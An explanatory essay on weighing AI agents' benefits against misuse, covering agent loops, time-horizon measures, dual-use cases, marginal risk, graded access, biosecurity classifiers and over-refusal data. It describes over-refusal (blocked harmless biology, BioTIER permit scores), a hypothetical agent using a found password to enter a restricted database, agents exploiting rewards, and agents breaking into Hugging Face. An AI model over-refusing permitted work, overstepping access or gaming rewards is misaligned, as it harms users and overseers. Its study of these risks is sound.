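# Do the benefits of AI agents in medicine, science and software outweigh the risk of their misuse?

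## What AI agents are, and what makes an ability dual-use

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or laboratory software, with little human direction. Drug companies, research groups and software firms use agents to look for medicines, analyse data and write programs. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. An agent can also do damage without being asked to. Some people who work on AI would offer agents to anyone who signs up, some would keep the riskiest abilities for vetted users, and some oppose general-purpose autonomous systems altogether.

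### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a general-purpose model that produces text in response to text. As a chatbot, the model answers a question and stops, leaving the person to act on the answer. In an agent, ordinary software runs the same model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes out a first step, perhaps a search query or a few lines of code. The software carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished, or until a person or a spending limit stops it. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a model becomes an agent through planning, memory, the use of outside tools and the ability to carry out complex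 workflows autonomously.

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find existing drugs that might block an enzyme the malaria parasite needs, and to propose twenty of them for laboratory testing. A chatbot would reply with plausible names. The agent drafts a plan, then searches the literature for the enzyme and for drugs that other groups have already tried. It fetches the enzyme's predicted shape from the public database built with AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. It writes a script to run a docking program, which estimates how well each drug would fit into the enzyme. The program halts because some files are in the wrong format, so the agent converts them and runs it again. Several of the best-fitting drugs look too poisonous to be useful, so the agent runs a toxicity predictor over the list, drops the most toxic and moves others up. The chemist gets twenty names with the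 evidence for each after typing one instruction.

Connecting the loop to laboratory robots extends it to physical experiments, an idea older than language models. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how Eve, a robot scientist for early-stage drug discovery described in 2015, used the results of one round of experiments to choose the next. Clinical testing remains slow with either kind of loop. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a molecule proposed by an agent can still face a decade of staged clinical testing.

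AlphaFold and the toxicity predictor in this example are specialised tools that each do one scientific job. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool as a fixed function M, which takes an input x, returns the output M(x) and then stops. An agent instead follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, which takes a goal G and a set of tools and produces a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The human still supplies G, at least in the systems that Wei and colleagues class as partly autonomous, but no longer picks the individual steps.

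### How long a task agents can finish

Errors can accumulate over long sequences of steps, so researchers often measure agents by the length of task they can complete. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. In a simple form, the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "50% time horizon" is h, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a human expert, not how long an agent can run.

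In late 2026 the best agents finish many software and research tasks that take a skilled person hours, but they fail at many others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents at the company succeeded unaided at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. METR's older task set had by then become too easy to measure the strongest models, and METR calls readings above 16 hours on it unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes much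 longer and more open-ended tasks. By this second-hand account, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents can complete longer tasks on benchmarks than in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's chart gives 4 hours at the same success rate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled people, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times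 faster. The choice of tasks probably also contributes, because a benchmark needs problems with a clear pass or fail.

Estimates of individual time horizons are also uncertain, more so than the finding that horizons are growing rapidly. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an unreviewed blog analysis, found that a systematic error in the human timings could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-fitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises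 between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Dual-use abilities

An ability is dual-use when the same knowledge or skill can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In the malaria example, the toxicity predictor helped keep poisonous drugs off the chemist's list by ranking molecules from dangerous to safe, but someone could use the same ranking to find the most dangerous ones.

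In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a model ordinarily used to design drugs could also propose toxic molecules. The model generated molecules and gave lower scores to those it predicted to be toxic. The group changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design for difficult cancer targets, reports that the system proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours of computation; the figure usually quoted is about 40,000. They included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the model predicted to be even more toxic. The group published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

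Nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules, so the high toxicity of the new ones is a prediction and may be wrong in many cases. The experiment also left out all the steps needed to turn a structure on a screen into a weapon, starting with making the substance. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that the experiment did show how easily a tool built for therapy can be redirected, even if the particular molecules would not have worked.

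The system was a specialised tool and not an agent, because people chose the objective, started the run and interpreted the output. The case is often cited in arguments about advanced AI in general, but a rule that restricted only general-purpose agents would not have covered the system. Developers also cannot remove a drug-design model's ability to predict toxicity without making it worse at designing drugs. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on a newer molecule generator, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds or designer drugs. The generator's developers respond with compulsory toxicity filters, which also have to rely on toxicity predictions.

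Agents change who can use such tools. Many advanced biological tools demand expertise in both biology and computing, because users have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. The agent took over these tasks from the chemist. The Frontier Model Forum calls this lowering the barrier to entry, and notes that an agent can do it without advancing biology at all. It treats raising the ceiling of harm as a separate possibility, in which agents help experts design something more harmful than they could have before. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. For example, a study may find that agents help novices a great deal with routine work without showing what a state laboratory could gain.

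Dual-use is also a matter of degree. Almost any knowledge could help a criminal, so the label is useful only where the harmful use is serious and closely related to the beneficial one. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, concentrates on tools that help to design, modify or optimise biological material, and largely excludes those for harmless classification or quality control.

### Misuse and unsanctioned action

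Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person who intends harm. Urbina's experiment illustrates it, although his group intended no harm. The other risk is unsanctioned action, in which an agent does something harmful or forbidden that no one asked for. In the malaria example, a user who asked for poisons would be misusing the agent. It would be unsanctioned action if an agent working for an honest chemist found a colleague's password in a shared folder and used it to get into a restricted database because the data there would improve the list.

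This requires no malice or awareness from the agent. An agent works towards whatever its instructions and training reward, which may differ from what people meant. Tomašev and colleagues observe that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding unanticipated exploits that collect the reward without meeting the real objective. In a simulation, such an exploit spoils an experiment, but when the agent has access to live systems, it can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

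The two risks call for different defences. Checking users' identities and refusing dangerous requests can hinder misuse, but these checks don't stop an agent from taking unsanctioned action while carrying out the honest chemist's harmless request. Limiting what the agent can access and monitoring what it does as it works are the useful measures against that risk. An agent that always did exactly what its user wanted would avoid most unsanctioned action, but it would be just as open to misuse, or more so. Some safeguards help with both risks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring tool calls, code execution and data access, because warning signs may be spread over many steps and never appear in a single exchange.

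### What "outweigh" can mean

Whether the benefits of agents outweigh the risks can be a question about total benefit and total harm, which suits a historian or someone deciding whether the world should have the technology at all. Developers and regulators usually have to decide whether to release one system, in one form, when other systems already exist, so they need to compare the benefit and harm that the release adds. If B is expected benefit and H is expected harm, releasing is better than the alternative when B(release) − B(alternative) is greater than H(release) − H(alternative). The alternative could be withholding the system, releasing it only to vetted users, or releasing it six months later with better safeguards.

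The two comparisons can have opposite results. Agents might do far more good than harm in total, while offering one particular ability to everyone adds a serious danger and little benefit beyond what vetted users alone could have delivered. Someone who thinks the world would be better off without agents might also accept that one more release changes almost nothing when the market is already full of similar products.

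In the safety literature, "uplift" means how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the next best means, usually an internet search. If 10 in 100 untrained people could complete some hazardous piece of laboratory work with a search engine, and 15 in 100 could with an agent, the uplift would be 5 in 100, because the other 10 would have succeeded anyway. The related term "marginal risk" means the risk added by releasing an AI system, compared with what people could already do without it. It depends on the uplift, how many people would try, and how much harm a success would cause. A small uplift may therefore add considerable risk if it helps with the step that stops most attackers, while a large uplift on a harmless step may add almost none.

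Much then depends on the baseline. A developer may argue that its agent adds little risk because a rival's product can already do the same things. That may well be true, but by the same reasoning the agent adds little benefit, so the developer cannot weigh the full medical value of agents against only the marginal harm of its own. The baseline also shifts with each release. If each of ten successive releases increases the number of capable attackers by 5% over the previous level, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the number will have grown by 63%.

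## The case for deploying agents broadly

Broad deployment means offering an agent to anyone who signs up, or publishing it for download. Its supporters hold very different views of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, about as slowly as electricity did. Mark Zuckerberg expects AI to exceed human ability within a few years, yet he also argues for wide access in Meta's August 2026 statement, *The Future is for Everyone*. The supporters' arguments are largely independent, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

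### The cost of delay

If an agent would help bring a medicine to patients sooner, some people die because a developer or regulator held the agent back. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say who would have lived. If a medicine saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay results in 5,000 deaths that it would have prevented. Delays also deprive people of income they would have earned with better tools.

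Zuckerberg also argues that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign laboratories race ahead. President Trump took a similar line in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, he called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax" and said new rules would ruin American firms while China raced ahead. Another opinion piece, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." Foreign competition is an argument for speed more than for access, because a government that cared only about its lead over China might prefer to keep its best models secret.

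The calculation of lives lost assumes that the agent's release date determines when the medicine arrives. If promising molecules are already waiting for clinical trials, holding the agent back for six months might delay the medicine by only one month, which would reduce the estimated lives lost from 5,000 to about 830. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that bottlenecks slow AI's effects, "both good and bad." Supporters reply that organisations learn to use a technology by experimenting with it, so starting late can delay adoption even when it takes decades. Zuckerberg also wants to ease the bottleneck by streamlining how the US drug regulator tests and approves treatments.

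Some people extend the argument from releasing agents to building much stronger AI. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, contends that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction, and that a pause would probably stall investment and be difficult to reverse. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models while companies stopped building stronger ones, and that today's models could still transform science and medicine. Her reply suggests that a pause in development would sacrifice fewer benefits, but it doesn't support withholding an agent that already exists.

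### Useful applications come from many users

Zuckerberg argues that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone. He alludes to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, and to Michael Faraday, who began as a bookbinder's apprentice, though such examples are easy to pick with hindsight.

Narayanan and Kapoor recount that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which they learned to do by experimenting across many industries. A dynamo maker could hardly have worked this out for them. Likewise, much of the knowledge that would make an agent useful in a hospital or a shipping firm is unwritten and held by the people who work there. A developer that chose its users in advance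 would have to guess who could find the best applications.

The spread of AI through research fits this account. According to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), scientists mostly used specialised AI tools before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Public release then gave researchers in every discipline direct access to capable general-purpose models. The uptake of these models shows that many scientists wanted them, but it doesn't by itself establish how much they discovered with them.

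Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, give another reason to expect discoveries: researchers' intuition leads them to a small part of the space of possible theories, and agents could search much more of it. But they also warn that when many groups consult the same models, their methods become more alike. A million users of one agent may therefore explore a narrower range of ideas than their number suggests. Jimenez and colleagues want AI scientists developed and used quickly, but only within reformed institutions and without offering every ability to everyone. Agents with access to biological design, chemistry or hacking tools would first have to pass safety evaluations, and their operators would restrict some abilities and keep audit logs.

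### Defenders need the same tools

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. Banks, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software have to find the flaws in their own systems, and supporters argue that such defenders far outnumber serious attackers. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen every system. He also expects defenders to have more computing power and so to get more out of the same model.

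Narayanan and Kapoor add that making models useless for finding bugs may hurt only defenders, because determined attackers can train models of their own. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's risks justify exceptional state powers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), gives fuzzers as a precedent. These programs feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, yet they became core tools of defence.

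Defenders already use agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first revealed the attack, and that staff then used analysis agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, but suggests that their policy may still be right because a country facing an abnormal technology must not slow its own defences.

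The case for broad deployment is weakest where attackers can move faster than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption, whereas a hospital has to buy the tool, train its staff and install fixes without interrupting care. The two also name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and recall that the first internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time. Outnumbering attackers helps defenders even less outside software, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it, while users can install a software patch within hours.

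### Practical obstacles stop most attacks

For biological and chemical weapons, supporters rely more on how hard the attack itself is. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Information about bioweapons is already widely available online, so Narayanan and Kapoor see bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because such attacks bring no profit. All three conclude that governments should control dangerous materials rather than knowledge, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

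Attacks were rare before agents existed, but this history doesn't show whether most would-be attackers lacked motive, materials or skill. That matters because an agent cannot supply a restricted material, but it might supply some of the skill by diagnosing one failed attempt after another. Zuckerberg would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear, which is sensible only if the first ones do little harm.

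The argument is also weak for computer security, where an attacker may need only a laptop and an internet connection. Supporters therefore base their case mainly on the number of defenders in software and on practical obstacles in biology.

### Restriction concentrates power

Restricting the strongest agents to vetted institutions requires someone to do the vetting and gives those institutions an advantage over everyone else. Zuckerberg compares this to a court in which one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins even when in the wrong. He argues that if every litigant had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now. He regards safety as a balance of power in which people with competing interests check one another, as the branches of a democratic government do.

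Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. When many applications depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restriction would also mean that only researchers at a few companies had the deep access that safety research requires.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that to fully enforce restrictions on AI, a government would have to limit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and even paid access to models on company servers. It would have to keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. They compare this with the US government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption software through export controls, proposed backdoors and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and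 shopping came to depend on encryption.

Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the choice between elite control and distribution to everyone false, since governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm or regulate high-risk uses. Letting everyone sign up also doesn't disperse much power, because a company that runs an agent on its own servers can still raise the price, change the rules or cut a user off. Only a downloadable model frees users from that control, so the argument for dispersing power supports open-weight release much more strongly than a popular commercial service.

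Meta has not always followed the principle. Earlier in 2026, it declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, but later pledged to open a version, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Zuckerberg also proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access. This head start would itself be a mild form of concentration.

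### Von Neumann's argument

The mathematician John von Neumann gave a more general reason to doubt that restriction can work. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He wrote that officials had kept classified military science apart from open science for only perhaps five years, and he expected any division of a technology into useful and harmful parts to break down within about a decade.

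Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in individual requests. An attacker running an email fraud might use a model to collect public information about a company's employees and then write a persuasive message to one of them. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the request for the message may contain nothing that distinguishes fraud from marketing, so a model that refused such requests to prevent fraud would also refuse honest marketers.

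Von Neumann's argument can support either releasing or withholding an ability. It implies that a developer who removes a harmful ability will lose a useful one, as with toxicity prediction in drug design. It also implies that a developer cannot release the useful ability without the harmful one, which is a reason to withhold both if the harm is grave enough. Von Neumann himself worried about technology. He thought prohibition unworkable, but he offered no general remedy, only a long series of small, correct decisions. His claim is about techniques, so it leaves open whether someone could separate trustworthy users from dangerous ones.

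### Rare catastrophes and resilience

The main objection is that if a few users can cause unlimited harm, no average benefit is certain to outweigh it. Suppose 100 million people use an agent, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to kill a million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, even though almost every user does only good. These numbers are invented, but they show why the experience of typical users is a poor guide to the total effect. A balance of power offers little protection, because ordinary users cannot undo a mass killing and the killer may not care about retaliation.

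In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that misuse of advanced AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but she rejects a strict regime to keep such models from spreading because she thinks it would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she favours resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This means placing the main defences outside the model, where attackers have to act. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the buyer learned the sequence from an agent or a textbook. These defences keep working even if a model's weights leak or a rival releases an equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restriction could gain only that much time.

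Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation used in the objection. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nobody has such a record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of the one-in-a-billion figure, but it applies equally to anyone confident that the true figure is lower. Other supporters appeal to experience with earlier technologies. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing defenders of technological progress, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that workable remedies are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

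Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI's value depends on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so any estimate of the benefits has to account for resilience. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming. Building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies can take a single executive order. Someone who accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's whole argument could still want to hold back a particular agent until the defences are ready.

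The reply also assumes that AI's abilities won't suddenly outpace those defences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to disprove claims about what it cannot do. Narayanan (2026) allows for this possibility in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the "normal technology" view unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

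### The factual claims behind the case

People can disagree about how much freedom or equality is worth and still investigate the factual claims on which the case depends:

- Earlier access to agents brings medicines and income forward, instead of lengthening the queue for trials and approvals.
- Many of the best applications come from users whom a developer would not have selected, and those users need the abilities that a restricted version would lack.
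- Defenders adopt agents quickly enough to repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.
- Shortages of materials, equipment and practical skill still stop most attackers who have an agent's help.
- Restrictions delay capable attackers by months rather than years.
- Audits, liability and competition cannot adequately check the power that restriction gives to a few firms and states.
- Governments and companies will build defences outside the model before dangerous abilities become widespread, and those defences can contain the worst that a single user could do.

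## The case for giving access according to risk

Graded access means that only vetted users get an AI agent's riskiest abilities, and everyone else gets a restricted version. Its supporters argue that benefit and danger come largely from different uses. Most people ask an agent to write software, analyse data or summarise documents, and almost none of this work could help someone cause mass deaths. Most of the danger comes from a few abilities, such as troubleshooting experiments with dangerous viruses. If a developer restricts only those abilities, the public loses little and vetted scientists can still use them.

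Supporters of graded access can accept von Neumann's argument about techniques because they try to distinguish between users instead. They would give a vaccine laboratory an answer about a virus that they would refuse to give an anonymous account.

OpenAI and Anthropic already run vetted-access programmes in biology. Google DeepMind is looking to offer its Gemini models in a similar way through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Many biosecurity researchers also favour graded safeguards, usually as one layer among several. RAND, a research organisation cited in the same article, warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. It suggests combining access restrictions with screening of raw materials, detection of misuse and deterrence.

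### Capability thresholds

A developer first has to decide which models need restrictions by testing each one against a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that calls for stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. As a precaution, the company gave this rating to an agent it released in July 2025, though it acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the next level, Critical, in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could itself use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

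Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a CB-1 model as one that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. On each company's scale, the lower level is mainly about enabling more people to cause harm, while the upper level is mainly about making worse harm possible.

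No one can ethically test whether a novice could build a weapon with an agent's help, so developers use substitute tasks. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a model five similar proteins and asks which one binds to a target. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI set the level of concern at 50%. The company reasoned that biological projects involve many steps, so a model becomes much more useful once it gets most of them right. If a project has ten steps and each works half the time, all ten will succeed about 0.1% of the time. If each step works 90% of the time, all ten will succeed about 35% of the time.

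A high score on such tests is weak evidence that a novice could complete a weapon. A score below the threshold doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, did not reach the company's next risk tier after expert testing, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this conclusion relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks OpenAI's November 2026 models probably don't deserve the Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident.

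A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it publicly with safeguards.

### Classifiers and false positives

Once a model needs safeguards, the developer has to decide which requests it should answer. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI's traffic-light scheme for its 2025 agent. The system blocks red requests, which seek direct help with bioweapons. Yellow requests could be used for science or for harm, and usually get only a general answer. Green requests concern basic science, and the agent can usually answer them.

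Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules separating permitted from restricted content, and train the classifier on examples produced from it. As a safety margin, they deliberately restrict some requests that are very likely harmless. When the classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user may still get a useful answer, so a false positive, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, often results in a worse answer rather than none.

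Even an accurate classifier produces many false positives when harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send a million requests and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones would stop 9 harmful requests and wrongly block about 10,000 harmless ones. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the harmful share of all blocked requests is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). In the example this is about 0.09%, or one blocked request in 1,100. Reducing f by 85% would still leave about 1,500 wrongly blocked requests, more than 160 for each harmful one stopped.

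Whether the classifier is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents as well as on these proportions. If each false positive wastes ten minutes, 10,000 of them waste about 1,700 hours. That loss is worth accepting if one of the nine blocked requests would have led to an epidemic, but not if none could have. The answer also depends on the model's marginal risk, so the same classifier may be worth using on a strong model and useless on a weak one.

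### The price of blocking biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. The launch met a swift backlash from AI researchers, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports, and users described harmless requests that triggered the safeguards. Some sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Such interruptions are worse for an agent than for a chatbot, because one blocked step can stall a task after hours of work. Anthropic defends the choice by saying that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. By that reasoning, a crude restriction can shorten the wait for users in other fields.

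In August 2026, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Patients and students gained most, since the new version allows far more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and basic biology. It still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

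It is hard to argue that restriction loses little in biology, because many new medicines start with molecular design. Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. It cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Graded access therefore preserves most of the benefit in biology only if vetted scientists can use the restricted abilities without much delay.

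Anthropic's pairs of models give a rough measure of what the general public loses when access is restricted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that only vetted users can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research by agents. The difference is well within the margin of error Anthropic gave when it ran the same test on Fable 5.1. The restrictions made more of a difference on a coding test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

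These results support the premise for the average user of an agent. But an average over many kinds of task does not show the loss to a toxicologist, whose everyday questions are the ones the classifier blocks. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and for Fable 5.1 it let an Opus model complete most of the tasks where the safeguards intervened.

### BioTIER

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, checks such safeguards from outside with a test called BioTIER. Experts with doctorate-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the highest tier covers a narrow set of catastrophic topics that developers should restrict. The middle tier covers potentially risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The lowest covers harmless biology that should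 be open to everyone, including questions close to the boundary.

The test gives two scores for a model offered to the general public. The refuse score is the share of prompts from the upper two tiers that the model declines, and the permit score is the share of prompts from the lowest tier that it answers. A developer could get a perfect refuse score by blocking all biology, so SecureBio reports both.

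On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. This shows that a developer can sometimes make a model refuse fewer harmless requests without having it answer more of the dangerous ones. Opus 5.5 still refused more than 40% of the harmless prompts in November, but the set deliberately includes borderline questions, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer refusals. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts throughout, but its refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month.

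SecureBio attributes both changes to blocks by the developers' screening systems, outside the models. It found a similar shift in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refuse score rose from 46% to 74% between runs. A safety report published at launch may therefore describe safeguards that the developer has since tightened or relaxed. BioTIER can detect such changes, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn from the prompts a model answers.

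### GPT-Rosalind and vetted access

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are an example of vetted access. The company released GPT-Rosalind-6 for biology and drug development on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights (the parameters that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI added no training data and did no further fine-tuning. The two models differ only in the limits on what they answer and who may use them.

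OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-6 with Astra, the public model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that it had developed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. Rosalind answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, when OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers to each question and gave no credit for refusals. Astra's additional refusals would account for roughly the whole 15-point gap if it could have answered most of those questions correctly. Astra therefore probably has much the same knowledge as Rosalind, so the safety of the arrangement depends on Astra's safeguards holding.

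GPT-Rosalind-6 did considerably better on scientific work than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Genomic data analysis, success on one attempt | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks supplied by practising scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself with the largest reasoning budget it tried, and the genomics test used a different configuration from the product customers receive. The gains more likely come from the stronger underlying model than from relaxed refusals, because the older model refused only 1.8% of the hazardous-biology questions. Comparing GPT-Rosalind-6 with Astra on the same scientific tasks would show more directly what vetted users gain.

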